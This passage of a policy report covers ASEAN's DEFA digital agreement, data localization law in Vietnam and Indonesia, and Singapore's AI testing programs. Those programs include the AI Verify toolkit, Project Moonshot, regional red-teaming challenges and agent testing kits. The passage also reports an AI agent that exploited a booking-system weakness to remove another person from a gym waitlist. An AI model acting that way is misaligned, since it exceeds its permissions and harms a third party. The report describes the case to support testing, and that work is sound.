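Analysts disagreed about how strict DEFA would be. In *Preparing for DEFA*, the European research institute CEIAS found it more comprehensive and demanding than the CPTPP in six of nine areas. CEIAS also expected Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and, to a lesser extent, Vietnam to seek more time. JETRO doubted that the agreement would bring genuine regional harmonization. Both assessments predate the final text, so neither settles the question.

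Gan's comments suggest considerable flexibility, since countries that are ready can begin an initiative and others can join later. They might, for example, allow data to move more freely in one sector, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Gan said this would let ASEAN avoid moving at the pace of its slowest member. But the members with the strictest data rules might then stay out of the projects that would test those rules.

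#### Source code

Singapore's trade ministry said that DEFA addresses the protection of source code, the human-readable text of a computer program (Abu Hassan, 2026, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*). Companies fear that a government will demand their source code as a condition of entering a market and then leak it to a competitor, but regulators may need to inspect it to investigate discrimination or a security flaw.

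Negotiators heard competing requests about source code and algorithms. The App Association (2025), a technology industry group, wanted to ban governments from requiring companies to disclose either as a condition of doing business. Civil society groups wanted governments to remain free to audit both, particularly in finance, energy and transportation, according to the Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, from the Jakarta research institute ERIA, recommended a compromise under which governments could not demand code in exchange for market access but regulators could still see it for legitimate purposes.

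The compromise seems sensible, but its effect on AI depends heavily on the wording. A language model's parameters matter more than the source code that runs it, which may be short and unremarkable. If the clause protected only source code, regulators might still be free to ask for the parameters or for private access to test the model, but if it also protected "algorithms", a developer could have grounds to refuse those requests.

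Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam have already accepted limits in this area as members of the CPTPP, which has rules on both localization and source code. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* explains that DEFA will exist alongside the CPTPP. Any new source code rule would therefore probably matter most to the other seven ASEAN members.

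#### Binding force and enforcement

When DEFA takes effect, a government that breaks one of its firm obligations will be breaking international law, whereas the AI guides don't legally bind governments or companies. This difference matters less in practice when the binding agreement contains soft promises, such as to "cooperate" or "encourage", because it is hard to prove that a government has failed to cooperate.

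Trade agreements also usually leave enforcement to governments. If a biased AI system denied a Thai farmer a loan, the farmer would need a remedy in Thai law. Another ASEAN government might complain if Thailand blocked its companies' data, but would have little reason to complain that Thailand had failed to regulate AI. ASEAN governments generally prefer to settle their differences privately.

According to Tech for Good Institute's *Unveiling the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, ASEAN expects members to comply with both its binding and non-binding instruments. This expectation gives the guides some political weight, especially with officials who meet their counterparts several times a year, but it is unlikely to stop a company from ignoring advice it finds expensive to follow.

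Supporters of DEFA care more about growth than about AI safety. ASEAN says the agreement could help the region's digital economy reach US$2 trillion by 2030, double the US$1 trillion expected on current trends. This looks optimistic compared with a report by Google, Temasek and Bain, cited by Cepeda, which puts the digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and expects it to pass US$1 trillion only by 2035. The two estimates may define the digital economy differently. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, notes a more modest benefit that is easier to believe, which is that common rules could lower compliance costs and help small businesses sell abroad.

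### ASEAN's statements with the United States and China

In October 2024, ASEAN's leaders adopted a statement with the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and another with China on building a sustainable and inclusive digital ecosystem, a broader subject that includes AI. Neither statement, adopted at summits in Vientiane, created legal obligations or asked ASEAN to stop working with the other power.

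The two texts reflected each partner's priorities at the time. The Biden administration was promoting AI safety, and China was offering digital development. ASEAN agreed to the safety language with a US administration that has since left office, and Washington has moved away from that emphasis, as in the AI Opportunity Statement.

Signing both statements kept ASEAN on good terms with both powers, but it required almost no concessions, so it is weak evidence of hedging. But China has gone further than the United States in trade law. An upgraded ASEAN-China free trade agreement, signed in October 2025, includes a chapter on the digital economy.

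### The case for voluntary rules

ASEAN's members differ widely in their ability to regulate AI. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* counted only six with explicit national AI strategies. To enforce a detailed regional law, every government would need inspectors, testing laboratories and lawyers who understand AI. Singapore could find these fairly quickly, but Laos or Timor-Leste could not, and an unenforced law might be worse than openly voluntary guidance.

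Voluntary rules can also make different national systems easier to connect. If companies in Thailand and Malaysia assess risk in similar terms, a Malaysian customer can understand a Thai supplier's risk assessment, which saves time even if the two countries' laws differ. But using similar terms does not oblige either government to accept the other's conclusions.

Guidance is also easier to revise than a treaty, which matters because AI changes every few months. ASEAN calls its guide a "living document" and followed it with the expanded version about a year later. Amending a binding agreement would have required new negotiations among all the members.

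### The case against them

Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow the guides. A company can announce that it supports all seven principles and change nothing, and it faces no penalty for a careless assessment. Careful companies are the most likely to adopt voluntary rules, but the public most needs protection from careless ones.

Critics also worry about who influenced the drafting. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent a draft of the guide to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The published version provides for future reviews "in consultation with industry partners" but gives no similar role to consumer or labor groups. Consulting companies is reasonable, since they know how their systems work. To show that companies weakened the guide, critics would need to compare drafts and find safeguards that ASEAN removed after a company objected.

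Lobbying over DEFA has included requests for specific treaty wording. EU-ABC's *DEFA Draft Text Suggestions* (2025), from a council of European businesses in the region, proposed, for example, a definition of "digital talent" that industry sectors could adapt to their own needs. Civil society groups were meanwhile asking to see the draft.

### Has anyone used the guide?

The best evidence that ASEAN's AI guide influences companies comes from the guide's own examples, but these show only that companies in the region can do what it recommends. Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate, has a committee of senior managers vet its AI projects. The consulting firm EY sorts its models into high, medium and low risk. Both already had these procedures when ASEAN published the guide, so they could not have adopted them because of it.

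Singapore's government gives the most detailed example. Its teams can experiment with language models without permission, but they need approval from a central AI group before testing a product with outside users and again before releasing it to everyone. Products for the public receive more scrutiny than internal ones, as do products that retrieve facts. Safeguards for a public chatbot can include "red teaming", in which testers try to make it misbehave.

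This system is enforceable in a way that ASEAN's guide is not, because a team cannot release its product without every approval. Any other ASEAN government could impose the same condition on its own ministries without waiting for a regional law, and could write it into its contracts with American and Chinese suppliers.

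## What do data localization rules in Indonesia and Vietnam achieve?

Vietnam has required companies to store user data in the country under two cybersecurity laws, and in August 2026 it set out fines for companies that ignore the requirement. Indonesia moved in the opposite direction in 2019, when it freed most private companies from a similar requirement, though banks and government bodies must still keep most of their systems in the country. Vietnam's rules help its police obtain user data quickly but do much less to protect that data from theft. Neither country's rules give the country control over an AI model that a foreign company trains and updates abroad.

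### What companies must store in Vietnam

Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law, in effect from January 2019, required domestic and foreign online companies to keep certain user data in the country. It left the details to the government. Dang and Thai, in *Cybersecurity Legislation's Upgrade*, write that these were pending from mid-2018 until Decree 53 took effect in October 2022. They found no specific penalties for breaking the decree.

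Decree 53 covered three kinds of data, which Hanoi Times' *Vietnam issues new regulations on storing data in cyberspace for local* lists:

- personal information about users in Vietnam
- account data, such as names, credit card details, email and IP addresses, recent logins and phone numbers
- data on users' relationships, meaning the friends and groups they interact with online

Companies established in Vietnam always had to store this data there. Tilleke & Gibbins' *What Do Vietnam's New Data Localization Requirements Mean for Domestic Enterprises* notes that this included foreign-owned subsidiaries. According to The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Cybersecurity*, companies operating from abroad had to store it there only if someone used their service to break the cybersecurity law and they then failed to cooperate with the authorities. The minimum storage period was 24 months. Global Referral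 Group's *How are foreign investors need to prepare for Vietnam's data localization regulation* found it unclear whether an encrypted copy would meet the requirement.

Vietnam's legislature replaced the 2018 cybersecurity law in December 2025. More than 90 percent of its 443 members voted in favor, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025). The new law took effect on 1 July 2026, and the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026) added detailed rules on 19 August.

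| | Companies established in Vietnam | Companies operating from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | Always | After an order from the Minister of Public Security |
| What they store | Personal information and account data | The same |
| Where | In Vietnam, in a form they choose | The same, and they must open a branch or representative office |
| For how long | At least 24 months | At least 24 months, with 12 months to comply with the order |

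The minister can issue such an order if people have used a company's service to break the cybersecurity law and the company has failed to comply with three written requests for help within six months. The rule covers online shops, payment services, social networks, games, "online applications" and online chat, so it probably applies to most consumer AI assistants.

Decree 333 narrows the old rule in one respect by dropping users' relationships from its list. It also partly settles the question about encryption. A company may choose how to store the data but must be able to retrieve it and hand it over promptly, so an encrypted copy that the company cannot open would probably not be enough. The storage period is less clear for Vietnamese companies, because the 24 months start when a company receives a storage request, but these companies must store data even without one.

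The law itself is stricter than the decree. Article 25 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025) requires every foreign company that provides online services in Vietnam and processes its users' data to store that data in the country and open an office there, even if the company has not committed a violation or left a request unanswered. Foreign companies get lighter treatment because of the decree, which the government could tighten without the legislature's approval.

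### Sending data out of Vietnam

Vietnam regulates transfers abroad separately. Its Personal Data Protection Law and the implementing decree took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DFDL's *Vietnam Personal Data Protection 2026*. A company that sends personal data abroad must assess the possible effects and file the assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of the first transfer. It also needs a contract with the recipient and must tell people where their data is going and why.

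The company can therefore start sending data before the ministry has reviewed anything, but the ministry may later order it to stop. *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (2026), from the American privacy think tank FPF, calls this a "state-supervised model". The ministry also runs the police and is responsible for national security, so its concerns may be broader than those of a privacy regulator, which might mainly ask whether a transfer harms the people concerned.

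Vietnam's Data Law, in effect since July 2025, adds a classification based on potential harm to the country. "Important" data could affect national defense, security, foreign relations, the wider economy, social stability or public health. "Core" data is important data that affects these things directly. The prime minister decides which kinds of data belong in each class. A decree issued the day before the law took effect covers transfers abroad and the supply of data to state agencies, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam launches national data center to lead digital governance*. Ordinary customer chats are unlikely to count as core data, but a large collection of health or financial records might fall into either class.

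### Small fines and the power to disconnect

The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) sets a fine of 100 million to 140 million dong for companies that fail to store user data in Vietnam. That is about $3,800 to $5,300 at the exchange rate in Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026). Many foreign companies would find paying the fine cheaper than setting up local storage.

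The more serious threat is that officials can force a company's telecommunications or internet service in Vietnam to stop if it ignores an order to store data. But the article granting this power refers to "national security-sensitive data", a phrase that does not appear in Decree 333's storage rule, so a company might dispute how far the power extends.

The largest fines concern data transfers abroad. Failing to file an assessment costs at most 50 million dong, or about $1,900. If a company skips the assessment or hides its data flows, and the data of at least 10,000 Vietnamese citizens then leaks, the fine rises to between 1 and 5 percent of its revenue in Vietnam. A company that ignored an order to stop and harmed national security would pay 3 to 5 percent. A foreign retailer that earned $20 million a year in Vietnam and lost a million customers' records this way could owe $600,000 to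 $1 million, and officials could also suspend its transfers for six to twelve months.

MLex's *Vietnam releases draft sanctions decree under Data Law* (2025) reported that the Data Law would get its own penalties, with proposed fines of up to $7,600 for transfers of important or core data that could affect national security. Oddly, these fines are lower than those Vietnam now applies to a large leak of customer records.

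### Indonesia's retreat from onshore data centers

Indonesia started with a broad rule, Government Regulation 82 of 2012, which required operators of electronic systems "for public services" to keep their data centers and backup centers in the country. The government justified this on grounds of law enforcement and national sovereignty over citizens' data. Companies were unsure what "public services" covered, and many private ones feared it included them.

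Since Government Regulation 71 of 2019, Indonesia's data localization rules have depended on who operates the system. Government bodies, and organizations that run systems for them, must still keep their systems and data in Indonesia unless the technology they need is unavailable there. Most private operators may store and process data at home or abroad, but they have to give Indonesian regulators and law enforcement access to it.

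Indonesia requires online platforms to register with the government. In July 2022, it temporarily blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the gaming platform Steam because they had not registered. A government that can block a foreign company's services has considerable power over the company, even if all its servers are in Singapore.

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022, which applied in full from October 2024, added conditions for transferring personal data abroad. A company must check whether the destination country protects personal data at least as well as Indonesia does. If the country does not, the company needs adequate and binding safeguards, such as a contract. If it cannot provide those, it must obtain the person's consent. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 2 percent of its annual revenue.

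Banks are the main private businesses that Indonesia still restricts from storing data abroad. The financial regulator, the OJK, requires them to keep their data centers and backup centers in the country unless it approves a foreign site, which it may do for purposes such as managing risk across an international banking group.

### The US trade deal and Indonesian data

Indonesia made its commitment on data transfers during tariff negotiations with the United States. President Trump had threatened a 32 percent tariff on Indonesian goods. Under the framework the two governments announced on 22 July 2025, the rate would be 19 percent, and Indonesia would provide "certainty" about companies' ability to move personal data to the United States. The White House said Indonesia would do this by recognizing the United States as a country with "adequate data protection" under Indonesian law.

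This wording matches the first test in Indonesia's privacy law. If Indonesia recognized American protection as adequate, a company would no longer need special safeguards or each customer's consent to transfer data to the United States. The company would still need a lawful reason to collect and use the data. The commitment did not oblige Indonesia to give its population records to Washington, which some critics had feared it would.

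Critics had a stronger reason to doubt that Indonesia could find American protection equal to that of its own 2022 law, which covers nearly every organization: the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Indonesia had also not yet set up the data protection agency that the 2022 law required, so no specialized body existed to make the finding. President Prabowo Subianto responded that negotiations were continuing. His ministers said transfers would follow Indonesian law and would mostly involve data that people already gave to services such as search engines and online shops.

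The two governments signed the full agreement in Washington on 19 February 2026. The next day, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorize them, which weakened the threat that had led Indonesia to negotiate. The agreement takes effect only after both governments complete their domestic procedures, so signing it did not change Indonesian law. Unless Indonesia formally recognizes American data protection as adequate, companies sending data to the United States have to meet the ordinary conditions of the 2022 law.

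### One assistant in two countries

Suppose a travel agency in Singapore sells flights to customers in Hanoi and Jakarta through an app. The app's AI assistant uses an American model running in the United States, and the agency saves every chat. A customer who wants a refund types in a passport number and explains that a relative is ill.

The agency can keep its Vietnamese chats in Singapore for now. If it ignored three requests from the Vietnamese police within six months, the minister could order it to store personal information and account data in Vietnam. Chat text is not itself on the list, but the passport number and the relative's illness are probably personal information even when the customer typed them in a chat, so the agency might find it simplest to store whole chats in Vietnam. It could also keep a copy in Singapore, since Decree 333 requires storage in Vietnam but does not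 forbid copies elsewhere.

If the agency opened a Vietnamese subsidiary to run the app, the storage duty would probably apply from the first day. Decree 53 treated such subsidiaries as domestic companies. The new decree does not define "domestic company", but a cautious lawyer would assume the same meaning. The rule thus gives foreign companies a reason not to set up in Vietnam, even though the policy is supposed to build local industry.

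Neither country requires a business like this one to use a model hosted domestically. The agency can send the chats to the United States if it meets each country's conditions for transfers. Vietnam does not require the assessment when people send their own data abroad, and the agency might argue that a customer typing into a foreign app is doing that. The argument is weaker when the agency then passes the chat to an American company.

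Training is harder to justify than storage because the customer shared the passport number to get a refund, not to improve a commercial model. In Vietnam, the agency should get consent for training or remove everything that identifies the customer. Decree 330 sets fines for using transferred data for purposes people did not agree to, and for re-identifying people from anonymized data. Indonesian law allows several grounds besides consent, including a company's legitimate interests, but the agency would still have to show that training fits one of them.

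| | Where the chats may sit | Where the model may run | Use for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, agency abroad | Abroad, until the minister orders local storage | Abroad, with a transfer assessment | With consent, or after removing identities |
| Vietnam, local subsidiary | A copy of the listed data in Vietnam | Abroad, with a transfer assessment | The same |
| Indonesia, travel agency | Indonesia or abroad, with access for the authorities | Abroad, if the transfer meets the privacy law | With consent or another legal ground |
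| Indonesia, bank | Indonesia, unless the OJK approves a foreign site | The same condition applies if the model is part of the bank's systems | The same, plus bank secrecy rules |

### Why local storage does not control a foreign model

A chat log records what a model did, but what the model does next depends mainly on how its developer trained it. If Vietnam ordered the travel agency to store every Vietnamese chat in Hanoi, the app would still send each question to the United States, where the model would compute the answer. The order would only add a copy of each exchange on a server in Hanoi.

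The developer could replace the model overnight with one that was worse at Vietnamese or more likely to invent refund rules. Officials reading the logs might notice the change, but only after customers had received bad answers, and they could not restore the old version. When Washington's order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, logs stored in Hanoi or Jakarta would have survived, but the assistant would have stopped working.

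Training on the chats also makes deletion harder to enforce. If a customer withdraws consent and a company keeps using the data, Decree 330 lets Vietnamese officials force the company to destroy it. A developer can easily delete a chat log, but removing the log's influence from a model already trained on it usually means retraining the model or using approximate methods that may miss something. Officials in Hanoi could order this, but they would have trouble checking whether an American or Chinese developer had complied.

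Local logs still have some value for oversight. An auditor could use them to count how often the assistant wrongly refused refunds, or to check whether it made more mistakes in Vietnamese than in English. But Vietnam's storage list covers accounts, payments, logins and phone numbers and omits the text of conversations, so it is better suited to identifying a service's users than to checking whether an AI system treated them properly.

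Other rules in Decree 330 come closer to controlling AI. Officials can fine a company that fails to explain how an automated system affects people, to let them opt out, or to allow human review of decisions that affect their rights. In serious cases, they can suspend an AI system for three to six months. These rules apply wherever the data is stored, as do many in Vietnam's separate AI law. A government could also require its suppliers to announce updates in advance and keep an older version available, or run a downloaded model on its own servers. Each of these would give it more control over the model than local storage does.

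### Are data safer at home?

Vietnamese officials and experts justify the rules mainly on security grounds. An expert from the National Cybersecurity Association called data the "new oil" and warned that leaks threaten national security, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam's new cybersecurity law makes history with legal data security framework*. The National Defence Journal's *New points of the 2025 Law on Cybersecurity* (2026) stresses that the law places cybersecurity under the Communist Party's leadership.

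Moving a database from Singapore to Hanoi would not stop a local employee from selling it, and much of the known harm in Vietnam happens inside the country. In the first half of 2025, Vietnamese police handled 56 cases of illegal trading in personal data, involving more than 110 million records, according to Nhan Dan's *From the Law on Personal Data Protection to data security*. The newspaper blamed careless users, weak penalties and lax control of data.

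In June 2024, hackers locked an Indonesian government data center in Surabaya with ransomware and demanded $8 million. The attack disrupted services at more than 200 government bodies, including immigration at airports. Most of the affected data had no backup. The data center met the localization rule, but Indonesia would have been better off with a second copy of the data elsewhere, even abroad.

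Localization protects against some foreign risks. Foreign governments have a harder time seizing data on a server in Hanoi or cutting off access to it, especially if a Vietnamese company owns the server. The protection is weaker if an American cloud company runs the server, because American law can require the company to hand over data it controls in other countries.

### Police access and surveillance

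Vietnam's rules seem to work best for making companies cooperate with the police. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025) requires an online company to give the Ministry of Public Security information about a user within 24 hours of a request, or within three hours if national security or someone's life is at risk. The ministry can make the request by email or telephone. Both deadlines apply even if the company stores its data abroad.

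A foreign company that answers these requests can therefore usually avoid local storage, while one that refuses may have to store data in Vietnam and open an office there. The office probably matters more than the storage, because it gives the police somebody to summon and fine. Without an office, the police may have to go through slow international procedures to get the contents of an account from an American company.

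Fast access to user information can help in a kidnapping or fraud case. But Vietnam's law also prohibits "propaganda against the State", distorting history and insulting national leaders, and Article 25 does not mention a court order for obtaining user information. According to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam issues new cybersecurity rules for domestic, foreign businesses* (2026), companies must verify accounts with a Vietnamese phone number or a national ID, and only verified users may post. Companies must also keep login records available for at least 12 months.

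AI assistants make government access to data more sensitive, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and political doubts that they wouldn't discuss in public. The travel agency's logs might reveal little beyond holidays and refunds, but a general assistant's logs could show the police what a user had been thinking about for months. Indonesia also requires companies to give the authorities access, so the risk of surveillance remained after it moved away from localization. Its rules show that a government can demand access to data without telling companies where to put their servers.

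### Cost and cloud investment

Local storage costs money because a company has to rent servers, copy data and protect it in one more place. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014), published by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, estimated the wider loss at 1.7 percent of GDP for Vietnam and 0.5 percent for Indonesia. Those figures probably overstate the cost of today's rules because they come from a simulation of a broad package of data restrictions, whereas Vietnam now lets most foreign companies store data abroad and Indonesia lets most private companies do the same.

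Supporters hope localization will attract data centers, but Indonesia's experience provides only limited evidence that it does. Alibaba opened a cloud region there in 2018, while the strict localization rule was in force. Google, Amazon and Microsoft opened theirs in 2020, 2021 and 2025, after the government had relaxed it. Vietnam kept its rule, and none of the four companies had a cloud region there by the end of 2025.

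This comparison shows that a country can attract the big cloud companies after dropping a general storage rule, and that keeping such a rule is not enough to attract them. It does not prove that localization drives investors away, since Indonesia has a much larger population than Vietnam and its banks still need local data centers.

The rules have also provided little leverage with other governments. In the trade talks, Indonesia offered easier data transfers, along with many other concessions, in return for a lower rate on a new American tariff. It could offer easier transfers only because its law restricted them, so the restriction had some value. But Indonesia did not obtain chips, training or any say over American models. Vietnam's rules will be tested when DEFA takes effect if the agreement's limits on localization have few exceptions.

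### Which suppliers benefit?

In Vietnam, data localization probably most benefits local companies that rent out servers, such as FPT and the military-owned Viettel. A company that has to store data in the country cannot simply choose a Vietnamese region from Amazon or Alibaba. The cybersecurity law also directly favors domestic suppliers by requiring state agencies and state-owned companies to prioritize Vietnamese cybersecurity products and to spend at least 15 percent of their digital project budgets on cybersecurity.

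A bank in Indonesia that needs local storage can choose among American, Chinese and Indonesian providers, so the local-storage rule favors companies that already have data centers there, whatever their nationality. The US trade deal would give American suppliers a slight advantage, because sending customer data to a model in California would become legally simpler than sending it to one in Hangzhou.

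John Lee (2026) argues in *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia* that localization can help China. He says stricter rules in the Philippines would have deepened the country's reliance on data centers that Chinese companies built and manage. He also describes how Alibaba Cloud expanded in Indonesia through a local partner, INDONET, which sells Alibaba's services and builds them into its own products. Google sponsored the research and competes with Alibaba in Indonesia, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is still plausible, because a rule that requires local servers helps whoever builds them quickly and cheaply. Lee counts $7.2 billion in Chinese digital loans and investments in Indonesia between 2017 and 2022, compared with $400 million in Vietnam.

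Strict localization could also help Chinese models, even where Chinese cloud companies are absent. An organization that had to both store and process its data at home could not use an American model that runs only in foreign data centers. It could instead run a downloaded copy of Qwen on a Vietnamese company's servers. Like the Jakarta bank, it would still depend on foreign suppliers for new models and chips.

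## How does Singapore test AI systems?

Singapore tests AI mostly by helping companies test their own products. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that both promotes and regulates the digital industry, writes the testing guidance. Its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, maintains free testing software. Both are voluntary. Since 2022, the tests have expanded from simple prediction models to chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of the tests are for finished applications, and Singapore has no known right to examine an American or Chinese model before its release.

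### AI Verify

AI Verify, which IMDA launched in 2022, is a toolkit designed to test models that sort or predict things. A bank in Singapore that uses such a model to approve loans, for example, would install the toolkit on its own computers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How it works*, the bank would supply a saved copy of the model and the data and settings each test needs. The toolkit then runs "black-box" tests, which feed data to the model and examine its answers without looking inside it.

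These technical tests cover three principles:

- **Fairness:** the toolkit compares the model's errors across groups. If the model wrongly rejects 9 percent of the women who would have repaid a loan but only 5 percent of such men, the results show the gap.
- **Explainability:** the toolkit estimates which inputs, such as income or age, affected the decisions most.
- **Robustness:** the toolkit alters the data slightly and measures how much accuracy falls.

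The bank also works through a checklist based on 11 principles, including accountability, data governance and human oversight. For each principle, the *AI Verify testing framework* gives an outcome to aim for, steps to take and evidence to record. The bank might state that a senior manager approves every change to the model and cite its written policy as evidence. This shows that the policy exists, but an outsider would have to visit the bank to learn whether managers follow it.

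The toolkit combines the test results and checklist answers in a report. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*, a company may call this an AI Verify report only if the unmodified toolkit produced it and it follows the official framework. A company therefore may not rewrite a test and keep the name, but it still chooses which model to test and which data to use.

An AI Verify report does not certify that a system is safe or free of bias. It sets no ethical standard, so the bank decides whether the gap between women and men is acceptable. The bank can hire an independent assessor or do the whole assessment itself, and it does not need IMDA's approval.

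The AI Verify toolkit's technical tests are a poor fit for chatbots. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) describes support for supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers. A chatbot is harder to score than a loan model because it can answer the same question well in many ways, while a loan model's prediction is either right or wrong. The foundation has since adapted the toolkit's checklist for generative AI and built separate software to run technical tests on it.

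### Project Moonshot and the starter kit

In 2024, the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, software that runs benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method) and helps with red teaming. In January 2026, IMDA added a starter kit with voluntary advice on testing applications built on language models. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the four risks the kit addresses: invented answers, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and vulnerability to prompts written to defeat safeguards.

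If the bank also had a customer chatbot, it could use Moonshot to check whether the chatbot reveals private data. Under the foundation's instructions, *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the bank would connect its chatbot to Moonshot and select the data disclosure test. It would then connect a second language model to judge the chatbot's answers, choose how many prompts to send, and start the test. Moonshot would convert the score into a grade from A to E and produce a downloadable report.

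A test needs enough prompts to catch rare failures. If a chatbot leaked data in one of every hundred attempts, a test with 20 prompts would miss the problem about four times out of five. The bank could then accurately report that its test found no leaks, while thousands of customers used the leaking chatbot every day.

The judge can also make mistakes. The example in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o can mark answers much faster than people, but it may miss an insult in Malay or mistake a fictional phone number for a real one, so the bank should have employees mark a sample of the answers and compare their marks with the judge's. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-based Applications for Safety and Reliability* warns that claims of assurance lack credibility without well-designed tests.

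### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Some of that advice came from a trial that IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025. They matched 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that almost all the applications were already in use when they were tested, and that people checked the output in most cases.

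AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) argues that most AI testing focuses on the safety of models and neglects the applications built on them. An application connects a model to a company's own documents, databases and procedures, and each connection can fail. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use, and is lower for a hospital's application than for a shop's chatbot.

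The participants had to work out which risks mattered for each application, and they rarely had suitable test data. Checking only the final answer often didn't show where a mistake had started. Using AI to grade the answers saved time, but people had to check the grades.

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a similar exercise, in which the testing firm and IMDA examined a search assistant for Singapore Airlines. Such an assistant retrieves documents and then writes an answer from them. If it gives a passenger the wrong baggage limit, it may have retrieved an outdated page or taken the wrong figure from the right one. A retrieval error requires better search, while an error in the writing step may require a different model or clearer instructions. Testers therefore need to see the retrieved pages as well as the answer.

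The foundation mostly published lessons about testing rather than scores for each product, which probably made companies more willing to take part. But it also means outsiders cannot tell how reliable the 17 applications were, which limits what the pilot can show about safety.

In July 2025, the government turned the pilot into a continuing program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It still matches companies with testers, and now also covers AI agents and risks such as data leaks. IMDA does not appear to have published the total number of participants or a list of failures from the sandbox.

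### Red teaming in Asian languages

IMDA's first regional red-teaming challenge tested language models for cultural bias. It ran in November and December 2024 with the help of Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that organizes AI evaluations, and partner institutes across the region. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) says that 54 experts in culture and languages attended the opening event in person. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. An online round brought the total to more than 350 participants, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

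IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists the four models tested: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Aya from the Canadian company Cohere, and a version of AI Singapore's SEA-LION built on Google's Gemma 2. Participants wrote prompts in English and their own languages, looking for stereotypes that might appear in everyday use. A participant might, for example, ask for stories about a nurse and an engineer to see whether the model always made the nurse a woman.

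Participants submitted 5,313 answers that they considered biased, and reviewers confirmed 3,222, or about 61 percent of those submitted. Ordinary users would presumably see a far smaller share of biased answers, because participants were trying to provoke stereotypes and submitted only the answers that seemed to contain them. The models produced bias more readily in regional languages than in English, so a company that tests its chatbot only in English may miss problems that its Thai or Vietnamese customers will notice.

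A second challenge in 2026 tested whether generative AI applications leak data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. ASEAN's working group on AI governance sent observers, which could help other members run similar tests. The two challenges tested different kinds of systems for different faults, so their results cannot show whether AI became safer between them.

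### Guidance and tests for AI agents

An agent can do harm even when it completes its task. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that a user had asked to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have counted this as a success.

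Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to assess and limit an agent's risks beforehand, make people accountable for it, use technical controls, and help users take responsibility for how they use it. For example, a travel agency could let an AI agent issue refunds of up to S$100 but require an employee to approve larger ones. The agency could also block the agent from opening customers' passport records and log everything the agent does.

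IMDA updated the framework in May with advice on systems that combine several agents and on agents from outside suppliers. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies gave feedback. The new case studies include Google and Workday from the United States and Tencent from China.

On 14 October, IMDA followed this with a starter kit for testing agents. Testers use an agent's activity logs to check which tools it used, what information it opened, what it decided along the way, and whether it stayed within its permissions. They also check whether the safeguards work. More than 20 companies that use or test AI advised on the kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Singaporean telecommunications company Singtel.

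IMDA also announced the first five companies in a program to accredit outside testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Chee reports that applicants undergo checks of their testing skills, track record, finances and ability to deliver. Accreditation gives a hospital that cannot judge a tester's methods some evidence that the tester is competent.

### The AI Safety Institute

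The Singapore AI Safety Institute does more of the research on advanced models. The government chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which works with IMDA, to serve as the institute in 2024. The institute studies how to test models, design them safely, verify the origin of content, and apply this research to public policy. It also takes part in joint tests with other governments.

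There is no known public figure for the institute's staff or budget. The Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* lists a $50 million grant from October 2022, but the grant covers the whole center and began before the institute existed. Treating it as the institute's budget would overstate what Singapore spends on testing advanced AI.

Two agreements in 2026 brought the government closer to American developers. In June, it agreed with Microsoft to explore ways to test the most advanced models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October, Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) and promised technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

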